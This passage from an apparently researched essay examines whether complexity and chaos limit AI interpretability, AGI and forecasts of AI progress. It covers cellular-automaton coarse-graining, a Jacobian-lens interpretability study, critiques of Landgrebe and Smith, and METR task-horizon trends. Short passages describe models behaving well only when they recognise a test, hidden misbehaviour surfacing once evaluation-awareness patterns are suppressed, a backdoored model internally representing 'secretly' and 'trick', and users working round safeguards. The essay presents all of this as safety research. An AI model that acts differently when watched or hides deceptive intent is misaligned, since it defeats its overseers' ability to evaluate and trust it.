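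This argument is circular if "complex" is defined to include unpredictability, as in Motter's definition. Defining the term by parts, feedback and adaptation avoids the circularity, but the first premise is then a generalisation from experience, supported only by examples of failure. Health workers succeeded in eradicating smallpox by 1980, even though the virus spread and evolved among billions of people who travelled, traded and sometimes refused vaccination.

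Many of the failures were also single attempts. People can learn from the feedback that defeats one fixed intervention and adjust the next, just as a pinball player watches the ball and corrects its course. Some cities whose new roads filled up have since reduced traffic by charging drivers to enter the centre, as Stockholm does.

The comparison is weakest on adaptation. Drivers keep adapting after a road opens, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Defenders of the argument reply that groups of neurons might come to act like agents with their own aims. In 2023 they conceded that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks, though they expected both.

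They also reply that a model in use is part of a larger system that includes its users, other programs and the internet. This is more convincing, because some users do search for wording that gets round a model's safeguards, and they adapt when the developer blocks it. That is a good reason to expect trouble from the people around a model, but weak evidence about whether researchers can understand what goes on inside one. The argument also doesn't involve chaos. They mention that small changes can have large effects, but don't base this on any measurement of how fast the changes grow.

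### Irreducible systems with simple descriptions

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, relies on computational irreducibility, the lack of any way to find a process's outcome faster than by running it. The steps are these:

1. Nobody can work out the detailed future of many ecosystems faster than the ecosystems themselves unfold.
2. A highly capable AI that acts in the world would probably be irreducible for similar reasons, such as the number of interactions and the new situations that the AI itself creates.
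3. No study of its internal data could then predict in detail what it will do in a new environment. The most efficient method is to run it there.
4. Coarse models can still give reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of things.

The essay concludes that mechanistic interpretability is unlikely to provide a reliable safety plan, especially in a short time.

For the first step, the essay quotes Beckage and colleagues, who study ecosystems and say in the quoted passage that irreducibility does not imply chaos. The second step is an analogy. In the discussion below the essay, its author points to a simple computer model in which changing one cell at the start can drastically alter what follows, and another participant appeals to chaos in the wider environment. Neither measures how errors grow in an AI system. The essay assumes both irreducibility and chaos, though these are reasonable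 assumptions for an AI's detailed interactions with the world.

The third step concerns prediction, which is different from understanding a mechanism, since some irreducible processes have very short rules. Several readers also objected that the important questions are coarse. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. People also predict one another fairly well from their goals and habits, without knowing anything about their neurons. The essay's fourth step allows for such predictions, so the disagreement is about which coarse facts people can learn from a model's internals.

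The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, used elementary cellular automata to study how often complicated processes have simple coarse descriptions. Each automaton is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them and suspected that most of the complicated ones are irreducible.

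Rule 146 is one of the complicated ones, and the pattern it produces looks random. It gives a 1 for the combinations 111, 100 and 001, and a 0 for the other five. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and replaced each block with one cell, which is 1 if the block is 111 and 0 otherwise. Three steps of rule 146 on the original row then correspond exactly to one step of rule 128 on the shortened row. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 before, so the shortened row's future is easy to predict.

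This works because three 1s in a row after a step can come only from five in a row before it. Each 1 must have come from 111, 100 or 001, and the combinations for neighbouring cells overlap, so the only way to fit three of them together is 11111. By the same reasoning, those five can come only from seven, and those seven from nine, which make up three full blocks.

An unbroken run of 1s with a 0 at each end therefore loses one cell from each end at every step. We can tell without running the automaton that a run of 101 cells will shrink to a single cell after 50 steps, whatever the rest of the row does. But this description leaves out everything smaller than three cells, which is eventually all that remains.

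Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser version of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including many of the complicated ones. They could not tell whether the other 16 have no coarser version or whether finding one would take more computing power than they had. Song and Grochow (2020) continued the search with larger blocks in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to replace blocks of seven cells with single cells, and trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years. Song and Grochow abandoned each candidate as soon as it led to a contradiction, so they could finish the search on a laptop. They found 56 new simplifications among the 256 rules, all with blocks of five or six cells. They found none for the original 16 rules, and nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no coarser version.

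These results help the optimists less than they might seem to. Nobody has proved rule 146 irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110, and the simplest coarse version they found for it carries almost no information. It records only whether a block of five cells is 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces and that therefore can't appear after the initial state. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes from this work that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description, but rule 110 shows that the description must also contain useful information.

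Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed a better example. In each cell they put a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The combined system is irreducible because of the letters, but the digits are easy to predict if you ignore the letters. Whether a model's intention to deceive its users would resemble the letters or the digits is an empirical question that can't be settled by showing that the whole system is irreducible.

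The 2022 essay's recommendation to run the model and watch it could also fail, because a deceptive model might behave well for as long as it recognises that it is being tested. One reader asked how anyone could detect this from behaviour without giving the model a real chance to do harm. Even coarse evidence from inside the model would then be valuable.

The essay also cites the Human Brain Project as a precedent. The project planned to simulate the brain from its neurons upwards and fell far short of its aims at a cost of $1.6 billion. The essay attributes the failure to irreducibility, but readers suggested that poor management and excessive promises could also explain it. Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers know every connection and the whole training procedure, and can repeat an experiment on exact copies while changing one number at a time.

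### What researchers have found inside models

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their argument by listing methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, generates the image that most strongly activates a neuron. Some neurons seemed to respond to specific things such as whiskers, but many turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for the network's decision. In 2020 researchers set layers of the network to random values and found that some of these maps hardly changed, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

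Similar problems arose with language models. A neuron in BERT that appeared to have one clear meaning no longer did when researchers tested it on a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and identified a group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons explained the model's answers less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions.

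The most recent disappointment on the list is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one concept. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that DeepMind's researchers gave this work lower priority in March 2025 after poor results. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

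These failures don't all have the same cause. A saliency map that ignores the trained weights would be useless for a simple network too. The BERT researchers had generalised from one dataset, and a second dataset exposed the mistake. The Chinchilla work fits the complexity argument better, because it was slow and its result was partial. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention two possible explanations for the failure of sparse autoencoders. Some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or the model may not use neat human concepts at all, and only the second would make the whole effort hopeless.

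By the end of 2025, some of the field's leaders had scaled back their goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working on specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's study of whether its model Claude Sonnet detects that it is being tested. In that study, simple steering, which Jones also used on his models, worked better than more complex methods.

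Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarised his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". Nanda was less gloomy in the interview itself. He praised probes, simple classifiers that read one fact from a model's internal activity, as boring but effective, and said he did not think the attempt to make systems safe was "completely doomed".

### Reading unspoken words

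A more encouraging result came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model could put into words even if it was not about to do so. At each layer, a language model represents each position in the text by a list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues calculated

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

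where h_final is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same position or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in h alters h_final, and E is the average over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a state by J and converting the result into token scores, as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens. (Farid's Lyapunov exponents come from the same kind of derivative, but the lens uses its average to read what a state means.)

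In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

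The researchers then tested whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They split the model's internal representation of each of many concepts into the part that the lens can express in words and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping it for another concept's counterpart moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size.

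This is coarse-graining in a working language model. At any moment the lens reduces a very long list of numbers to at most about 25 words, which help to predict what the model will report and how it will reason. They do not predict everything it does. If researchers replace the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model reads a Spanish text, it will identify the text as French and give "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it will still continue the text in Spanish. The lens misses much of the processing behind ordinary fluent writing.

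The lens also showed words relevant to safety that watching behaviour alone could miss. During some tests of the model's behaviour, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", although the model had not written either word. Suppressing the patterns linked to these words sometimes brought out bad behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

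Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate. Apart from some extensions, it names only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The concepts it can express account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. They were also studying models made by their own company, Anthropic. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published with the paper, Nanda reports that he reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. He expects the method to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

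(Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable part of the model's activity with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and reason with. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind this comparison, see close parallels and also important differences. The lens works as a tool whether or not the comparison holds.)

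### What each side expected

Nanda's 2023 analogy with source code set a very high standard, and by 2025 he no longer expected the field to reach it. The sceptics have so far been right about complete reverse-engineering, but some of the optimists' forecasts are not due yet. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in April 2025 for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

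Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" and that planners should assume the mechanistic approach would not succeed. The success of simple steering and probes fits their expectation that large-scale patterns would be more useful than detailed circuits. The Jacobian lens could support either side, because it reads patterns spread across many neurons, as they recommended, but its developers also intervened on those patterns to find out what they cause, as Kästner and Crook recommended. The lens makes "roughly nonexistent" hard to defend as a description of the field's returns today.

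The 2022 essay forecast that detecting a deceptive intention from internal data would be at least as hard as predicting behaviour from genes. The appearance of "secretly" and "trick" is weak evidence against this, because the researchers had trained that model to misbehave and knew what they were looking for. The essay's main claim was about new environments, where nobody has shown that such readings stay reliable. The essay also allowed that interpretability would slowly yield some useful information, which makes its forecast difficult to refute.

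None of these writers used complexity to make a quantitative prediction that an experiment could contradict. Schoenholz and colleagues made one when they predicted how the trainable depth of a network varies with its starting weights. The compression premise could also provide one. Researchers could measure how long an explanation must be to predict a single behaviour, such as adding two numbers or refusing a harmful request, with a given accuracy in models of increasing size. If the length grew in proportion to the number of weights, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right even about explanations that answer one question. If it hardly grew, the size of the model would be no obstacle to explaining that behaviour.

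## The argument that complex systems make human-level AI impossible

Engineers built today's language models without understanding how they would work inside. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that nobody could build human-level intelligence in this way or any other. They set out the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in 2022. Their target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as humans do. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

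1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they expect great things from narrow AI, such as translation software. But they claim that mathematics rules out AGI, which is a stronger sense of "impossible" than being beyond today's technology or breaking a law of physics. They also say that no machine will ever match a crow's general cognitive performance.

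The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) applies the same argument to large language models and adds a discussion of practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. It also has a new chapter on the limits of physics.

### Seven properties

Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, goes through the properties that the book ascribes to complex systems. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, which appeared in 2023, he explains them roughly like this:

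- The system evolves, so that its parts, their types and its boundaries change.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways, as proteins in a cell do.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
- The system is non-ergodic, which means that averages over its possible states do not predict its path.
- An energy source keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
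- The system is chaotic.

Landgrebe and Smith have said that any one of these seven properties is enough to make a system complex. In that case step 3 is false, because the logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic and one line of algebra models it exactly. If a system needs all seven to be complex, step 4 becomes uncertain. Simon notes that researchers still debate how much chaos there is in a healthy brain, which may instead operate near the boundary between order and chaos.

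He also finds several of the properties in neural networks. A network's weights change during training, its layers do different jobs, and training can get stuck in one valley of the loss, which makes it non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer's output can resemble that of a complex system without the computer being one. But step 3 is about what a program can model, and a program can model something without sharing all its properties.

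### Good enough for what

The book calls a model adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements. It also requires the model to be synoptic, meaning that engineers can use it to build or emulate the system or a component of it. Since adequacy depends on the requirements, step 3 cannot be true or false until someone specifies them. A weather model is adequate for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow, but not for deciding whether to take one at three o'clock on a particular day next month.

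In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that computers can partly emulate the mind, just as a forecast partly emulates the weather. To rule out human-level AI, they would therefore have to show that intelligence depends on something a partial emulation must leave out.

The book has a short general argument for step 3. Every computer program is what Landgrebe and Smith call a logic system, roughly a system whose behaviour people can predict with logic and the equations of physics. They conclude that a program can only model other logic systems. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Simon objects that this confuses the model with what it represents. A weather simulation can represent storms even though it runs on a processor that follows exact rules.

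Landgrebe and Smith argue for step 3 mostly by going through the known modelling methods and explaining why each fails. That could show that no current method works, but it cannot establish mathematical impossibility. One of the book's own examples of the mathematically impossible is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. His proof covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, and Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof about brains.

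Another of the book's examples is that no exact formula can give the paths of several bodies attracting one another by gravity. Simon points out that NASA nevertheless hit an asteroid 160 metres wide with a spacecraft, using approximations instead.

Walid Saba, an AI researcher, considers the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. But in his review, also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), he objects to the word "never" because somebody might eventually discover the mathematics that minds require. The book argues that this would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that nobody has even proposed one. This is a reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time, but it doesn't show that it is impossible.

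An anonymous reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten raised a different objection in *Your Book Review* (2023), based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer that the principle is only a conjecture, and that using it would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, constants and starting conditions, not that its dynamics would be uncomputable if these were known.

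This changes the argument. In 2022 they wrote that the obstacle was not any shortcoming in the data, but missing starting conditions are a shortcoming in the data. They now claim that nobody could collect enough information to simulate a brain particle by particle. That is surely true, but it counts against AGI only if intelligence requires such a simulation.

### One brain, a typical brain and the same abilities

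"Emulating the brain" could mean predicting what one particular brain will do, simulating a brain that behaves as some human might, or building a machine that does what brains do by other means. Simon separates the first meaning from the other two, and pinball illustrates why. Nobody can predict a real ball's path for long, but programmers can easily write a video game in which the ball moves as real balls do. Similarly, meteorologists can't say which houses a hurricane will hit next week, but they can simulate realistic hurricanes.

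Chaos in the brain would therefore be a problem for people who hope to live on as exact digital copies of themselves, but not for simulating a typical brain, which is hard for other reasons. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all of its neural connections but still cannot model its behaviour, which is good evidence that brain simulation is a long way off.

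But AGI is impossible only if the third project is impossible too. Simon compares the argument to a claim that a 1980s drum machine cannot make music because it cannot reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Drum machines do sound different from drummers, but people made hit records with them.

Step 1 is supposed to exclude other routes to intelligence. Yet in their book, Landgrebe and Smith praise AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which outperformed the best human players without modelling their brains. They call this narrow AI because Go has fixed rules, and a win at Go certainly does not show that a machine could cope with everything people face. But since a machine can match one human ability without emulating the brain, they need a separate reason why a broad range of abilities would require emulation.

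Step 2 has a similar weakness. Saba observes that people can build systems they cannot model, such as programs that rewrite themselves as they run. Language models are a more familiar example. Landgrebe and Smith accurately describe them as very long equations, but those equations model the machine, not the brains that produced its training text. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss before training finished without a model of how people write.

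The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that if people can build complex systems without understanding them, the book's arguments may instead show that nobody can formally guarantee an AI's safety. This conclusion is close to the previous section's objection to certifying a whole model as safe, and it needs much weaker premises than the claim that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith also argued in 2026 that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would follow only one path. But a person also follows only one path and has no such model. Landgrebe and Smith say that people still respond adequately to new situations without preparation. If so, an exact simulation of a person would do the same.

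Simon points out that people who can't predict the weather pack both sun cream and an umbrella, and that most investors fail to beat the stock market. He argues that if coping with the weather and the market requires adequate models of them, then humans don't cope, and if it doesn't, then machines may not need such models either. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but deny that it is theirs.

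### Learning chaos from examples

Experiments with chaotic systems help show what a machine can learn about a system that it cannot predict for long. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak, Edward Ott and colleagues at the University of Maryland trained neural networks on data from a simulated chaotic system, without giving them the equation behind it. The equation describes, among other things, the flickering front of a flame. The researchers used reservoir computing, in which a large recurrent network keeps its random connections and training adjusts only the weights that read out its activity. They ran many of these networks in parallel, each forecasting one stretch of the front.

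The forecasts stayed close to the true path for about eight Lyapunov times. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time (1/λ), and about 3,000-fold in eight. Staying close for another eight would require a starting error about 3,000 times smaller. The network had learned the system's rules quite accurately, but, as with any other forecaster, reducing the starting error could extend its forecasts only logarithmically.

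The group had reported in 2017 that such a network can keep producing the right long-run statistics after it has lost the true path, and that they could calculate the original system's Lyapunov exponents from its output. It was in effect a good simulation of a typical flame front. (A network's exponent can be wrong if its records are coarse, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues found.)

In 2023, William Gilpin, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems. The best stayed accurate for up to about two dozen Lyapunov times. A year later, he and Yuanzhao Zhang tested general forecasting models that had not been trained on the systems they were forecasting. These did about as well as models trained specially for each system, particularly when data was scarce.

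The experiments refute the idea that chaos prevents a machine from learning a usable model, but they do not show that anyone could learn a model of a brain from recordings. The data came from simulations with fixed equations and little or no noise, while a brain forms new connections and nobody can record all of its activity. Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of these results, because their 2026 paper relies on non-ergodicity and no longer includes chaos in its list of properties.

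### Averages that do not describe anyone

A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters of a process that is not ergodic. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round, because one win and one loss together leave 90 per cent of the money (1.5 × 0.6).

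After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 have £13,150 on average. A gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence, and about one in seven has made a profit. These figures can be calculated in advance, so a process can be non-ergodic and still have exactly predictable odds. The logistic map at r = 4, by contrast, is chaotic but ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith warn that the simple gamble does not represent real complex systems. They argue that machine learning's guarantees hold only if new data comes from the same distribution as the training data. In a non-ergodic world, they say, the distribution always changes, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

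This argument conflates non-ergodicity with a changing distribution, but the two can occur separately. Suppose a box holds trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, and someone draws one and tosses it repeatedly. The process is non-ergodic because each coin gives all heads or all tails, while the average over coins is one half. Yet the distribution never changes, and a program trained on tosses of enough coins will learn to predict every later toss from the first.

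Machine-learning systems often fail when the distribution of their data changes, as it does in real life, but the lack of a guarantee that they will work does not make failure certain. In 2021 Ling-Wei Kong and colleagues trained reservoir computers on chaotic systems at a few values of a constant, none of which caused a collapse. The networks then accurately predicted the value at which each system would collapse, although their training data included no collapse. This worked because the underlying rule stayed the same while the behaviour changed. Whether human life contains enough stable rules of this kind is an empirical question, and people have no guarantee of handling new situations correctly either.

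### What machines were not supposed to do

The clearest predictions are about language. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) wrote that machine-learned models "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue" outside highly restricted contexts. Smith told Digital Trends that the book grew out of a paper about why neural networks fail at language modelling. Neural networks are now the standard language models, and millions of people talk to them about whatever they like, so the prediction has failed on any ordinary reading of "cope".

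Part of the reasoning was that nobody could collect a representative sample of human conversations. There are far too many, since if each turn allowed 1,000 sensible replies, there would be 10³⁰ possible conversations of ten turns. But as with the similar estimate for weather forecasting, the number matters only if a program has to find a matching case in its records.

After ChatGPT appeared, Landgrebe and Smith said that chatbots could not sustain a conversation that meets any psychologically demanding human need. In a trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, more than in the waiting-list group. The trial does not show that Therabot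 equals a human therapist, because staff monitored the conversations and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, but it is strong evidence against the claim that chatbots cannot meet any such need.

The 2026 paper predicts that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this prediction was already false. Many of Zhao and colleagues' small transformers could add numbers longer than any in their training data. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers choose new problems every year.

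Landgrebe and Smith cite research in which reasoning models failed on longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The rules of that puzzle stay the same as the stack grows, so this particular failure has more to do with length than with novelty. If the prediction is about new kinds of problem, Landgrebe and Smith would have to say how different a problem must be to count as new.

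Their criticism of benchmarks is stronger. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Its models and others could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, and 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems OpenAI audited were flawed. Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers them.

Landgrebe and Smith also point out that leading models scored only about 23 per cent on a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out in September 2025. By December, OpenAI was reporting 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that weak benchmarks cannot prove AGI impossible, and that language models are very effective at programming if people review the output carefully.

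Other claims are too vague to disprove. The book says that machines will not "master" human language, but a critic can always find some use of language that a machine has not mastered. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought in 2023 that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. Landgrebe and Smith now accept that the models' syntax is "mostly" correct, but say that they still understand nothing. No conversation could settle whether a machine understands, however well it performed. The claim about crows is equally hard to test without a list of the things a crow can do that a machine never will.

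Some of Landgrebe and Smith's scepticism has held up. In 2020, Elon Musk predicted that AI would overtake humans within five years. The University at Buffalo responded "not by 2025, not ever" in its 2022 announcement of their book, and AI had not overtaken humans by 2025. Landgrebe and Smith have also said that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground. No robot can do this yet, but one that could would disprove their claim.

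## Forecasts of AI progress

Landgrebe and Smith are confident about what machines will never do. Other sceptics say that nobody can know how AI will develop, because its progress depends on researchers, companies, investors and governments who all react to one another. These groups form a complex system, but nobody has measured how fast small differences in it grow, which would be necessary to show that it is chaotic.

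Some complexity researchers forecast technology anyway. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple forecasting method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, in *How predictable is technological progress?* Doyne Farmer is a physicist who helped develop chaos theory in the 1980s and has long worked with the Santa Fe Institute.

### Trends with random shocks

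The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, with better and worse years along the way. Farmer and Lafond describe this as

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the cost does not return to its old trend line after a shock.

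To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and assume that this average will continue for τ years. The variance of the error in y is then

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ shocks that have not happened yet. Each has variance σ², and the variances of independent shocks add up. The second term comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m shocks has variance σ²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and therefore its variance by τ².

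Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the five most recent changes in cost, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks add up faster than independent ones would. With a correction for this, the model matched both the average size of the errors and how often large ones occurred.

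The price of solar modules, for example, had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, with a σ of 0.15, and Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes. Between 2013 and 2030, the expected fall in the logarithm of the price is 1.7, which takes the price to less than a fifth of its starting level. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, and the correction raises it to about 1.03. The chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 was therefore about 5 per cent.

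The errors grow far more slowly than they would in a chaotic system. With 16 past changes, the formula's typical error 20 years ahead is 6.5 times the error one year ahead, whereas an error that doubled every year would grow about 500,000-fold over the same period. Better information also helps differently than in a chaotic system, because a longer record reduces the formula's second term but no measurement made today can reduce the first, which comes from future shocks. Chaotic processes may well cause some of those shocks, as when a storm closes a factory, but the forecaster can treat them as noise.

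Long forecasts can still miss the cost by a large factor. When the horizon τ is much greater than m, the second term dominates and the error in the logarithm of the cost grows in proportion to τ. The error in the cost itself therefore grows exponentially, because of parameter sensitivity rather than chaos.

Farmer and Lafond's record looks slightly better than a forecaster at the time could have managed, because they used hindsight to choose which technologies to include. They dropped 13 of the original 66 because they had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. There was also some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead. A different formula would probably not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with Wright's law, which relates cost to total past production,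 and found that their errors were usually similar in size and direction.

### How long a task AI can complete

The first difficulty in forecasting AI progress is finding something that can be measured for long enough. The most widely used measure is METR's task horizon, which is how long a task takes people when AI agents succeed at it at a chosen rate, usually 50 per cent. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to agents' success rates on software and research tasks of different lengths.

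In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates of models' task horizons, based on 228 tasks. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR fitted exponential trends to the leading models from three starting dates. The last two columns below extend those trends two years from Opus 4.5.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task horizon after two years |
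|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 256 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the three forecasts are just under two weeks, about six weeks and 40 weeks, so the highest is 23 times the lowest. The choice of starting date matters more than the scatter around a trend or the measurement of the latest model. METR's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of between 23-fold and 114-fold, a ratio of about five. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a ratio of about four.

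In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to the tested maximum of 16 yearly changes. That favours using the trend since 2019. But a longer record helps only if the underlying growth rate stays the same, and AI developers changed their methods in 2024, when they began to train reasoning models. A forecaster has to decide whether the pace of progress since then reflects a lasting change, a temporary one or luck, and seven years of data are not enough to tell.

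The tasks also affect the trend. METR's previous estimates, which used 170 tasks and more models, gave a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days, compared with 89 in the revised estimates. This difference alone raises the growth forecast over two years from about 105-fold to 300-fold. The revision raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent.

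METR warned in January that it was running out of tasks hard enough for the latest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a task horizon of about 12 hours, longer than any of the three trends would have given. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is compatible with all three. In May, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, along with METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

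Lee also notes that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much office work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that the models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. These data cover only a few months, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, even an accurate forecast of METR's task horizon covers only one kind of task.

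### When AI speeds up AI research

All three of METR's trends assume a constant doubling time. If AI systems help to build their successors, each generation could arrive faster than the last. The simplest equation for this is

x′ = k x^(1+ε)

where x is the level of the technology, x′ is its rate of change and k sets the overall pace. When ε is zero, growth is exponential. When ε is positive, the percentage growth rate rises as x rises. Starting from x = 1, the solution is

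x(t) = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε)

which goes to infinity at t = 1/(εk). With k equal to 1 per year, that takes 10 years if ε is 0.1 and 5 years if ε is 0.2.

| Years | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 29 | 55 | 165 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 8 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million | – |

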